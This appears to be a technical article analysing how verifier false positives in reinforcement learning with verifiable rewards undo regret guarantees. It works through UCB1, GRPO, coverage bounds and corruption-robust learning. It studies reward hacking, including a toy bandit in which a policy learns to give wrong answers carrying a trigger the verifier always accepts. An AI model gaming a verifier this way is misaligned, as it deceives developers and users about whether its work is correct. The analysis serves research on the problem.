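# How verifier false positives undo the exact-reward assumption in online reinforcement learning theory

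## Exact rewards in online reinforcement learning, and what a false positive is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a reward, a number that scores what it did. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can be a table of moves for a board game, or it can be a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training changes the policy to raise its expected reward. Theorists often judge a training method by its regret, which is how much less total reward the learner receives than a comparison policy would, usually the best one available.

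Developers now train language models in this way on rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics. These checks sometimes pass a wrong answer. The theory's strong guarantees for learners that gather their own experience assume that the reward is right on average, which is not true when a check passes the same wrong answer every time.

### Fixed datasets and fresh trials

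In online reinforcement learning, a learner runs its current policy, receives a reward, updates the policy and runs the new one. An offline learner instead trains on a fixed record of an earlier policy's actions and the rewards that followed, and it cannot try other actions.

If an offline learner's log holds ten thousand trials of option A and none of option B, no method of analysis can tell from the log whether B is better. Offline guarantees therefore assume coverage, which means that the data put enough probability on whatever the comparison policy does. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) uses the most common measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient. Each policy under consideration has a ratio for each situation and action, which is the probability that the policy reaches that situation and takes that action, divided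 by the probability that the dataset puts on the same pair. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. A value of 10 means that no policy reaches any pair more than ten times as often as the data do. In the example, the coefficient is infinite if any policy under consideration sometimes chooses B. Some offline methods need the data to cover only the comparison policy.

An online learner needs no such dataset, because it can try B. If its estimate of B is too high, the trials return lower rewards than predicted, and the learner lowers the estimate, whereas an offline learner might never correct it. This correction is the main benefit of exploration, and it depends on the trials returning B's true reward.

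### UCB1, the simplest guarantee

The multi-armed bandit isolates this point. In each round, the learner pulls one of K arms, or slot machines. Arm i gives rewards between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean μᵢ. The highest mean is μ*, and the gap between the best arm and arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ. Regret after n rounds is the sum, over all arms, of Δᵢ times the expected number of pulls of arm i.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave an algorithm for this problem, UCB1, which needs no prior knowledge of the arms. It pulls each arm once and from then on always pulls the arm with the largest index:

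index of arm i = (average reward of arm i so far) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and nᵢ the number of pulls of arm i. The second term is a bonus for ignorance. It shrinks as an arm accumulates pulls, and it creeps up for an arm that the learner neglects, so the learner never abandons an arm for good. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of UCB1 after any number n of rounds is at most

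8 · Σ (ln n) / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δᵢ

where the first sum runs over the arms that are worse than the best. Regret grows with the logarithm of n, which is very slow. Take two arms with means 0.9 and 0.6, one of the cases on which Auer and colleagues ran simulations. Over 100,000 rounds, a learner that always pulled the worse arm would lose 30,000 units of reward. The bound for UCB1 comes to about 308, and ten times as many rounds would add only 61 or so. Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that regret in this problem has to grow at least logarithmically, so there is no better rate to hope for.

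In a Markov decision process, unlike a row of slot machines, an action earns a reward and also moves the learner to a new state, so a good choice may pay off only several steps later. Optimism still works there under certain conditions. Xie and colleagues analysed GOLF, an optimistic algorithm that learns from episodes of H steps each and chooses from a set of value functions (predictions of future reward). They showed that with high probability its regret over T episodes grows no faster than H·√(C·T), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of that set. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. One condition is that the set be complete, meaning that looking one step ahead from any function in it gives another function in it. The other is that C, the coverability coefficient, be small. C is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any dataset could have,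 even one designed by somebody who knew the whole process. Such a dataset only has to be possible; the learner doesn't need to have it or know what it would look like. Xie and colleagues also proved that the weaker kind of coverage, of the comparison policy alone, is not enough for efficient online learning. Exploration therefore removes the need for good data, but the environment must still satisfy part of the old coverage condition.

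### Where the true reward enters the proof

The proof for UCB1 is short. Suppose the algorithm pulls a worse arm i in round t. At least one of these must then hold:

- the best arm's average lies below its mean by at least its bonus;
- arm i's average lies above its mean by at least its bonus;
- arm i's bonus is still more than half the gap Δᵢ.

The last becomes impossible once arm i has had 8 ln n / Δᵢ² pulls. The other two require an average to stray far from its mean, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability of each by 1/t⁴ for any given numbers of pulls. These probabilities add up to a constant over all rounds and all possible numbers of pulls. So the algorithm pulls arm i about 8 ln n / Δᵢ² times, plus a constant, and multiplying by Δᵢ gives the theorem. In the example with means 0.9 and 0.6, the algorithm pulls the worse arm at most 1,028 times in 100,000 pulls.

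The inequality relates the average of the rewards that the learner observed to their expected value, so the theorem applies to the true reward only if the observed and true rewards have the same expected value. Auer and colleagues remark that the rewards need not be independent, as long as each observation from arm i has expected value μᵢ given the earlier ones. This is about the mildest form of the exactness assumption. Rewards may be noisy within their range, but they must be correct on average. In the Markov setting, Xie and colleagues build exactness into the set-up by defining the observed reward as the value of the reward function for that state and action.

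A small calculation shows why noise and bias behave so differently. Let an arm have a true reward of 0.6, and let a fair coin add or subtract 0.1 at each pull. After 100 pulls the typical error of the average is 0.01, and after 10,000 pulls it is 0.001. Now let every reading be 0.1 too high instead. The average settles at 0.7, and further pulls only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The trial that ought to expose the overestimate confirms it. (If every arm read 0.1 too high there would be no harm, since the gaps would stay as they were. The trouble comes from a bias that favours some arms over others.)

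### Rewards from a verifier

*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier methods trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer, and used its scores as the reward. RLVR replaces the reward model with a deterministic function that checks each response and returns a fixed positive reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In bandit terms, each complete response is an arm, and the prompt determines which arms are available.

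The checking program is the verifier, V, and it comes in three main kinds. Tests run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs will pass. Proof checkers, such as the Lean kernel, go through a formal proof step by step. They certify that the proof establishes the formal statement, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that they do not certify that this statement expresses the intended problem. Graders compare a response with a reference answer, either by rules for matching strings and formulas or by asking another language model. They can misjudge whether the two match, or accept a wrong response because of its wording.

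The training algorithm most closely associated with RLVR is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes for each response an advantage:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update then pushes up the probability of responses with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest. Suppose the verifier accepts two responses out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted responses is in fact wrong, its advantage is still +1.73. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

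Unlike UCB1, GRPO has no bonus for rarely tried responses and explores only by sampling from the policy it is training. The proof of the logarithmic bound therefore does not carry over to GRPO, even with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a weaker result, an idealised analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. Because the analysis holds for any reward of 0 or 1, they conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

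### The four outcomes

Let c be 1 if a response does the intended task and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the verifier's verdict. Let V be 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. There are four possible combinations of c and V, shown here with invented counts for 1,000 responses from one policy.

| | Correct (c = 1) | Wrong (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (V = 1) | true positive: 380 | false positive, or accepted error: 30 |
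| Rejected (V = 0) | false negative: 20 | true negative: 570 |

Four quantities describe a policy π. The acceptance rate A(π) is the probability that the verifier accepts a response from π, here 0.41. The success rate S(π) is the probability that a response is correct, here 0.40. The false-positive mass φ(π) is the probability that π produces an accepted error, here 0.03. The wrong share q is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, φ/A, here about 7%. A equals S plus φ minus the probability of a false negative. In the table, A is close to S only because the errors in the two directions happen to nearly cancel.

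These quantities all differ from the verifier's false-positive rate, which is the fraction of wrong responses it accepts (30 out of 600 here, or 5%). They also depend on the policy as well as the verifier. If training makes the policy ten times as likely to produce the 30 accepted errors, φ rises from 0.03 to 0.30, even if every verdict stays the same.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide the accepted responses in the same way, under the simplifying assumption that there are no false negatives. They observe that the RLVR objective is the acceptance rate averaged over prompts, so it does not depend on how the accepted responses split into correct ones and accepted errors. The verdict is thus a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the true reward and which differs from it in at least some cases. True regret counts correct responses, and proxy regret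 counts accepted ones. If UCB1 is run on verdicts, with fixed responses as its arms, the bound of Auer and colleagues holds unchanged for proxy regret.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model verifiers this way, as a noisy channel with one error rate for wrong responses and another for correct ones. If both rates are 10%, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time is accepted 82% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time is accepted 58% of the time. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but the better policy is still accepted more often, which holds whenever the two error rates add up to less than one.

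A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, so a policy can repeat it. A trigger is a property that makes the verifier accept a response whether or not it is correct. When an incorrect response has a trigger, the verifier always produces a false positive, and the reward is too high.

### Verifiers treated as exact

Much of the RLVR literature uses one symbol for both V and c. *Tulu 3* defines the reward as given "if correct", and *F-GRPO* (2026) defines it through an indicator that the response "is correct". This may just be shorthand. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) refers in passing to its "(ground truth) outcome verifier", and according to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also calls exact answer matching unhackable.

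Other works make the claim outright. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", meaning the pursuit of the verifier's approval at the expense of the task, because a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". That is nearly true of compilers, but a compiler establishes only that a program compiles, while the reward depends on whether it passes the tests. A paragraph later, the survey concedes that a policy will exploit gaps in a test suite that is not exhaustive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly names the "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of RLVR, then allows for one failure mode, solutions that pass verification without being correct, which are false positives.

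Researchers disagree about how much damage false positives do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that RLVR is robust to verifier errors and any hacking comes from the base model, and another that training amplifies the hacking.

The bandit proof gives a reason not to be reassured by a verifier's determinism, as people often are. The *Technical Survey* requires both determinism and reproducibility for RLVR. Determinism removes random noise from the verdict, but averaging would have handled that noise anyway. A deterministic verifier that accepts a wrong response once will accept it every time the policy produces it.

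## A bandit in which one wrong answer always passes

Suppose a bandit has two arms, each a strategy for answering a stream of similar questions. Arm 1 is to try to solve each question, which gives a correct answer 60% of the time, and the verifier judges all of these answers accurately. Arm 2 is to always give a wrong answer containing a trigger that makes the verifier accept it. The arms' mean rewards are 0.6 and 1 if reward is based on the verifier's acceptance, but 0.6 and 0 if it is based on correctness.

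UCB1, the optimistic algorithm from the previous section, receives only the verdicts. Based on these, arm 2 is the best arm, and arm 1 is worse by 0.4. For this gap and 10,000 rounds, the bound that Auer and colleagues proved limits the expected number of pulls of arm 1 to about 465. All the other rounds go to arm 2.

| | Expected pulls in 10,000 rounds | Proxy regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
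| Arm 1 (honest attempt) | at most 465 | at most 186 | 0 |
| Arm 2 (wrong, always accepted) | at least 9,535 | 0 | at least 5,721 |

So proxy regret stays below 190, as the theorem guarantees, while true regret exceeds 5,700 out of a possible 6,000. A learner that chose an arm by coin toss in every round would have a true regret of only 3,000. If the verifier correctly rejected arm 2, the same algorithm would pull that arm at most 209 times and have a true regret of at most 125.

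The better a learner optimises the proxy reward here, the higher its true regret. The figure of 465 is a loose upper limit on UCB1's pulls of arm 1. Setting the two arms' indices equal after 10,000 rounds suggests that UCB1 would pull arm 1 about 94 times, for a true regret above 5,900. A learner that knew in advance that one arm always passes could do even better on the proxy by starting with arm 1 and abandoning it at its first rejection, which comes after 2.5 pulls on average. Its true regret would be about 5,998. Extending training from 10,000 to 100,000 rounds raises UCB1's guaranteed true loss per round from 0.572 to 0.597, because the few hundred pulls of arm 1 make up a smaller share of the total.

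Suppose the verifier accepts arm 2's wrong answers at random with probability p. The outcome depends on which arm has the higher acceptance rate. Below p = 0.6, that is still arm 1, and the learner eventually settles on it, though this may take a long time. At p = 0.5, the bound allows about 7,400 pulls of arm 2 in the first 10,000 rounds, but only about 11,100 in the first million. Above p = 0.6, arm 2 has the higher acceptance rate, and the learner never recovers.

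For the same reason, a low false-positive rate is weaker protection than it sounds. If we add 98 arms whose answers are always wrong and always rejected, the verifier accepts only about 1% of wrong answers, counting each arm once. Yet over 100,000 rounds, UCB1 pulls each new arm at most about 96 times and arm 1 at most 580 times, which leaves at least 89,900 rounds for arm 2. UCB1 favors the arm with the highest acceptance rate, and an average over arms reveals little about that rate.

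### Splitting the true regret

The example is an instance of a general identity. Write ν(π) for the false-negative mass, the probability that policy π produces a correct response that the verifier rejects. Then, as the table of four outcomes showed,

A(π) = S(π) + φ(π) − ν(π)

Let π* be the comparison policy and πₜ the learner's policy in round t. Solving for S and summing the difference over all rounds gives

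Σ [S(π*) − S(πₜ)] = Σ [A(π*) − A(πₜ)] + Σ [φ(πₜ) − φ(π*)] + Σ [ν(π*) − ν(πₜ)]

The left-hand side is true regret. Now assume that the verifier has no false negatives and that the comparison policy makes no accepted errors. Two terms vanish, and what remains is

true regret = proxy regret against π* + Σ φ(πₜ)

The classical bounds limit only the proxy regret. They are stated against the policy with the highest acceptance rate, but they also hold against π*, whose acceptance rate can be no higher. Neither the proof for UCB1 nor the analysis of GOLF for Markov decision processes limits the sum of φ(πₜ). If the false-positive mass levels off above zero, this sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

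The sum of φ(πₜ) may grow faster than true regret, because proxy regret against π* can be negative. In the bandit, π* always pulls arm 1. Each pull of arm 2 has an acceptance rate 0.4 higher than that of π*, so 9,535 such pulls contribute −3,814 to proxy regret. They also contribute 9,535 to the sum of φ(πₜ). Adding the two gives a true regret of 5,721, as before.

Accepted errors lower the success rate only to the extent that they displace correct responses. Suppose that training moves 10 points of probability from wrong responses that the verifier rejects to wrong responses that it accepts. The acceptance rate and φ each rise by 10 points, which makes the policy look better, but its success rate does not change. In the bandit, by contrast, every pull of arm 2 replaces an attempt that would have succeeded 60% of the time.

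### When a task has several steps

For a task with several steps, state visits take the place of responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the occupancy measure, which gives for each state and action the share of its time that a policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps discounted. A policy's expected return is then simply the average reward under this distribution. If each step earns 0 or 1 and the verifier errs only by accepting, the return on verdicts exceeds the true return by the share of visits that fall on wrongly rewarded pairs. This share is the multi-step φ, and the identity above holds with it unchanged. (For undiscounted episodes of H steps, multiply by H.)

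φ can grow more easily in a task with many steps. Suppose a 20-step task has a state that the policy cannot leave, and the verifier wrongly rewards every step spent there. If the policy has a 1% chance of entering that state at each step, it spends about 10% of its steps there on average. Raising the chance to 5% increases that share to about 39%, so a small change in the policy's choices at each step can greatly change how often it visits the state.

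Laidlaw and colleagues found this in a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the policy sets insulin doses and the proxy reward prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy alone had a median true reward of −599 (in thousands), compared with −72.6 for the policy it started from. Penalising changes in the action probabilities raised the median only to −74.8, while penalising changes in the occupancy measure raised it to −47.6, which is better than the starting policy. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model writes a single response to a prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train models over many turns or with tools.

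### Coverage comes back

We need a bound on the sum of φ(πₜ), and an obvious approach is to measure false positives. Suppose we audit responses drawn from a distribution μ, such as the model before training, and find the false-positive mass φ(μ). (Here μ is a distribution over responses, not an arm's mean as before.) We then need to work out what this measurement implies for a later policy π.

Let e(y) be 1 if response y is an accepted error and 0 otherwise. Then

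φ(π) = Σ π(y)·e(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · e(y)

Replacing every ratio by the largest one gives the ratio bound:

φ(π) ≤ (largest π/μ) · φ(μ)

Alternatively, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares. Under μ, the average square of the ratio π/μ is 1 + χ²(π‖μ), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1. The average square of e is just φ(μ), since e is 0 or 1. This gives the χ² bound:

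φ(π) ≤ √( (1 + χ²(π‖μ)) · φ(μ) )

Both inequalities are elementary, and neither can be improved in general. If μ pulls arm 2 of the bandit 1% of the time, a policy that always pulls arm 2 has a ratio of 100 and a χ² of 99. Both bounds then allow φ to be as high as 1, which is its actual value for this policy.

Either bound can be the tighter one. Suppose φ(μ) is 1% and training changes almost nothing except one response, whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The largest ratio is 100, so the ratio bound is 100%, which is useless. The χ² bound is about 10%, because χ² is an average and a response that remains rare hardly affects it. If instead no response becomes more than twice as likely, the ratio bound is 2% and the χ² bound can be as weak as 14%.

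Either way, the guarantee again requires coverage, because it depends on how well μ represents π. Exploration had removed the need for a dataset that covers good behaviour, but limiting accepted errors takes an audit that covers the bad behaviour the learner will find later. If the model gives arm 2's answer once in 100,000 responses before training, an audit of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it.

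Two published results have the same form. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pick a good response from a base policy with an imperfect reward model. It measures the model's error as its average squared difference from the true reward under the base policy. For a binary verifier without false negatives, this error equals φ of the base policy, since the squared difference is 1 on wrong responses that the verifier accepts and 0 elsewhere. The analysis uses the χ² bound, up to a constant, because the paper defines χ² with an extra factor of ½. The paper's examples of a *true* reward include whether a response passes a proof checker or a unit test suite. Applying the theory to false positives requires treating that verdict as the imperfect reward instead.

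Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret. It depends on the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, which is the average of π*/π_base over responses from π* and equals 1 + χ² in the notation above. If this coefficient can be as large as C*, where C* ≥ 16, then every selection algorithm has regret of at least ¼·√(C*·ε²) in some case, where ε² is the reward model's error. With C* = 16 and ε² = 1%, this bound is 0.1. The result covers numerical rewards in general, so the worst case need not involve a binary verifier. Still, it shows that a better selection algorithm alone cannot remove the square root or the dependence on coverage.

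Best-of-N samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Their upper bound for it contains a term √(N·ε²) that grows with N, and they show that for some reward models the regret does grow this way. With binary verdicts, if several responses pass and the algorithm picks one of them at random, the share of returned responses that are wrong is the base policy's q, however large N is. That share is 7% with the invented counts of the previous section. On hard prompts, though, most of the responses that pass may be wrong from the start.

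The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues works with correlation. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 under the base policy, then for any policy π whose visits the base policy covers,

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Gains are relative to the base policy, σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it, and χ² compares the occupancy measures. Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 400 are correct and accepted, 30 are accepted errors and 570 are rejected errors. The verifier's verdicts then have a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, and most people would call it a good verifier. If the policy changes to produce only the 30 accepted errors, its acceptance rate rises from 0.43 to 1 and χ² is about 32. Under the theorem, the success rate could fall by up to 0.41, and it does fall by 0.40, to zero.

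Developers commonly restrain a policy with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. Because of the logarithm, the divergence grows slowly when a rare error becomes much more likely. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one accepted error from one in a million to 10% and scales everything else down to compensate. The KL divergence from the old policy is only about 1.06, while χ² is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the best possible regret however strong it is, whereas a χ² penalty of the right strength achieves it up to a constant factor.

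The common cause is that optimisation shifts the distribution. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call the result an error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on its data but leads to a policy with large regret. They prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret, so measuring the error is worthwhile. The ratio bound gives a sense of how low the error would have to be for a verifier, since keeping φ below 5% after some responses have become 1,000 times as likely requires an audited φ(μ) of at most 0.005%.

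### Why corruption-robust learning does not help

False positives are wrong rewards, and some existing theory deals with online learners that receive wrong rewards. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner whose episodes mostly follow one fixed Markov decision process, the nominal one. An adversary may corrupt some episodes by replacing their rewards and transitions with anything it likes. The number of corrupted episodes is the corruption budget C (not the coverability coefficient). The learner doesn't know C or which episodes are corrupted. Lykouris and colleagues have outliers in mind, such as click fraud in advertising or patients who don't follow their prescriptions in a clinical trial.

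Their algorithm runs several base learners in parallel and sends each a different fraction of the episodes (about a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on). A base learner that receives less than 1 in C of the episodes gets at most about one corrupted episode on average. Its estimates are therefore nearly clean, and it can rule out actions for the base learners that receive more data and more corruption.

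Two later works improved on the result. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of the corruption instead of counting episodes, and separate the budget for rewards, Cʳ, from the budget for transitions, Cᵖ. Their algorithm keeps returning to every policy, so that heavy corruption early on becomes diluted as more data arrive. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, run algorithms with different guesses of the budget side by side and choose among them. With T episodes, and leaving out logarithms and the factors for the number of states, actions and steps, the worst-case bounds are these:

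| | What the budget measures | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | number of corrupted episodes, C | (1 + C)·√T + C² |
| Chen and colleagues | size of reward errors Cʳ and of transition errors Cᵖ | √T + (1 + Cᵖ)·(Cᵖ + Cʳ) |
| Wei and colleagues | total size of all errors, C | √T + C |

With 100 fully corrupted episodes out of 10,000, the bound of Lykouris and colleagues is 20,100, which is more than a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 could lose. The bound of Wei and colleagues is only 200. A verifier's error changes the reward but not the transitions, so Cᵖ is zero and the bound of Chen and colleagues shrinks to √T + Cʳ as well. According to Wei and colleagues, √T + C matches a known lower bound.

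In the nominal problem, arm 2 has a reward of 0, but the verifier reports 1 for it in every round. The later works define the corruption in a round as the largest error over all states and actions, whether or not the learner visits them, so every round adds one unit to the corruption budget C. After 10,000 rounds, C is 10,000 and √T + C is 10,100, although no learner could lose more than 6,000. A better algorithm would not fix this, because Lykouris and colleagues show that regret of C·H, for episodes of H steps, is unavoidable in the worst case, and here that is the entire reward. Their own algorithm also fails here because it relies on corruption becoming rare in a small enough sample, and this error occurs in every episode.

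The learner also cannot detect the fault from its data. Consider a second bandit in which arm 2 is always correct and the verifier makes no mistakes. In both bandits, arm 1 passes 60% of the time and arm 2 always passes, so no learner can tell them apart from verdicts. If a learner pulls arm 2 an expected N times in T rounds, its true regret is 0.6·N with the faulty verifier and 0.4·(T − N) with the perfect one. Reducing one regret increases the other. The best compromise is to pull arm 2 in 40% of rounds, which gives a regret of 2,400 over 10,000 rounds in either bandit. A corruption-robust algorithm is guaranteed low regret when the corruption budget is zero, as it is with the perfect verifier, so it must choose arm 2 in both.

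Wei and colleagues mention algorithms with sublinear regret even against an adversary that sets a new reward function in every round. These results count regret in the rewards that the adversary hands out. When a verifier supplies the rewards, they therefore bound only proxy regret, and regret in the true reward can still grow linearly.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this case because it aims to model "systematic, persistent mismatches". In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with a reference policy's and report which they prefer. For each source, the gap between its preference probability and the ideal one may total at most ω over all episodes. Shi and colleagues prove a regret of about √(K/M) + ω and a matching lower bound. Extra sources therefore help only while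 ω is below roughly √(K/M), which for 10,000 episodes and four sources is 50, or an average error of half a percentage point per episode. They also construct a case in which a learner that pools all the labels and takes them at face value has regret of order min(ω√K, K).

The limit on ω has to hold for every sequence of policies the learner might run, and a false positive breaks this assumption however persistent the mismatches are meant to be. If one wrong answer reliably receives a preference it doesn't deserve, a learner that keeps producing it adds the same amount to the sum in each episode, so ω must grow in proportion to K. Adding more sources wouldn't help if they all shared the error.

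### Small errors everywhere

An error in every round can be tolerable if it is small. If the observed mean reward of every arm is within δ of its true mean, the best arm can look at most δ worse than it is and the chosen arm at most δ better, so true regret exceeds proxy regret by at most 2δ per round. With δ = 0.01, that adds at most 200 over 10,000 rounds. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the same result for a learner that infers its rewards from verbal feedback, where an approximation error of 2δ at each step adds up to a term of order δT. Replacing the budget in the bounds of Wei and colleagues with T times the largest error in any round also gives a bound of this type.

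The term is still linear in T, but many people would accept it for a small δ. It also sometimes overstates the regret. Random errors of 10% in each direction shift an arm's mean by up to 0.1, so the term would add 0.2 per round. But these errors don't change the order of the arms, so UCB1's true regret still grows only logarithmically.

A binary false positive violates the premise. For a fixed response, the verdict is 1 and the truth is 0, so δ is 1. The bound then allows a loss of 2 per round, although the largest possible loss is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions of a good proxy that rest on this kind of uniform limit for much the same reason: in many realistic cases, the proxy is far off in a few states.

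Treating whole policies as the arms can preserve the premise only if there is a limit on how far training can move from the audited distribution and φ is low enough there to begin with. A policy π that rarely produces accepted errors has a small average error, φ(π), even though each of those errors has size 1. But δ must be at least φ(π) for every policy the learner might reach. Without that limit, the learner might reach a policy that produces the accepted error every time, for which φ(π) is 1.

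## How training divides probability between correct and wrongly accepted answers

A verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer and to an accepted error. A learner can therefore reach the maximum acceptance rate by producing only correct answers or by producing only accepted errors, which is the worst case from the previous section. The outcome depends on the policy's update rule and the model's initial probabilities. The calculations below keep the verifier fixed and assume it has no false negatives unless they mention them.

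### A penalty on change leaves the wrong share alone

Developers often train a policy to maximise its acceptance rate minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

A(π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a single prompt, and suppose that training can give each response any probability. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires V(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] to have the same value for every response y, so the best policy is

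π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(V(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted response, right or wrong, has its old probability times e^(1/β)/Z, and every rejected response has its old probability times 1/Z. The false-positive mass φ and the acceptance rate A therefore grow by the same factor, and the wrong share q = φ/A does not move.

In the invented counts from the first section, 380 of 1,000 responses are correct and accepted, 30 are accepted errors and 20 are false negatives. With β = 0.5, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which raises the acceptance rate from 0.41 to 0.84. φ roughly doubles, from 0.030 to 0.061, and so does the success rate, from 0.40 to 0.78. As β approaches zero, φ approaches q, which is 7.3%, and the success rate approaches 92.7%. So on a single prompt, this kind of optimisation produces more accepted errors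 without favouring them over accepted correct answers, and the model gets better at the task.

GRPO replaces the verifier's verdict with an advantage, but all accepted responses to a prompt in the same group still have the same advantage. In a large group with acceptance rate A, the gap between the advantages of accepted and rejected responses is 1/√(A(1 − A)). Suppose that each round of training finds the exact policy that maximises the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The odds of acceptance after each round are then the starting model's odds times e^(gap/β), where the gap is calculated from the previous round's acceptance rate. For β = 2 and a starting acceptance rate of 0.41, the rate is 0.66 after one round and settles at 0.67. By then, correct accepted responses and accepted errors are both 1.63 times as likely as they were under the starting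 model.

Mroueh, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), gave the idealised analysis of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi cite. He derived a closed-form recursion for the optimal policy and proved that its probability of success converges to a fixed point under mild assumptions and exceeds the reference model's. "Success" here means a reward of 1, so with an imperfect verifier the theorem guarantees a higher acceptance rate. This implies a higher rate of correct answers only if q does not rise too much, and real training updates a network's parameters in small steps, which may change q.

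### Sampling until something passes

Instead of training the model, a developer can sample responses until the verifier accepts one. As with best-of-N in the previous section, drawing more samples does not change q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − q. The accuracy of the penalised optimum also approaches 1 − q as β goes to zero.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The verifier was the original unit tests, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Weaker models had a lower ceiling because a larger share of their accepted programs was wrong. Some ceilings were below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched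 it with any amount of resampling. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than 10% of accepted programs were wrong.

In these experiments, the share of false positives also grew with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks. Easy tasks tend to pass within a few attempts, leaving hard tasks, on which a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model whose parameters are set to match Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

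With these parameters, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% for tasks that first pass on the second attempt and 58% for those that first pass on the third. With more attempts it approaches 63%, the share of passing programs that are wrong on hard tasks. Resampling without limit still raises accuracy from 56% for a single attempt to 72%, so it is worth doing if a wrong program is no worse than having no program. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to give up after two failed attempts. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, with harm four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plot, even with free computing. False positives increased much more steeply for some models than for others, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

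Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the score that counts as a pass. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the fraction of correct responses that pass against the fraction of wrong ones that pass. Call these fractions t and f. Resampling then has an accuracy of

S·t / (S·t + (1 − S)·f)

for a model with success rate S, so the ratio t/f determines the ceiling. A stricter threshold usually improves this ratio but rejects more responses, which means more samples for each answer. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time and t/f can't exceed 20, however strict the threshold. Its accuracy then can't exceed 69%.

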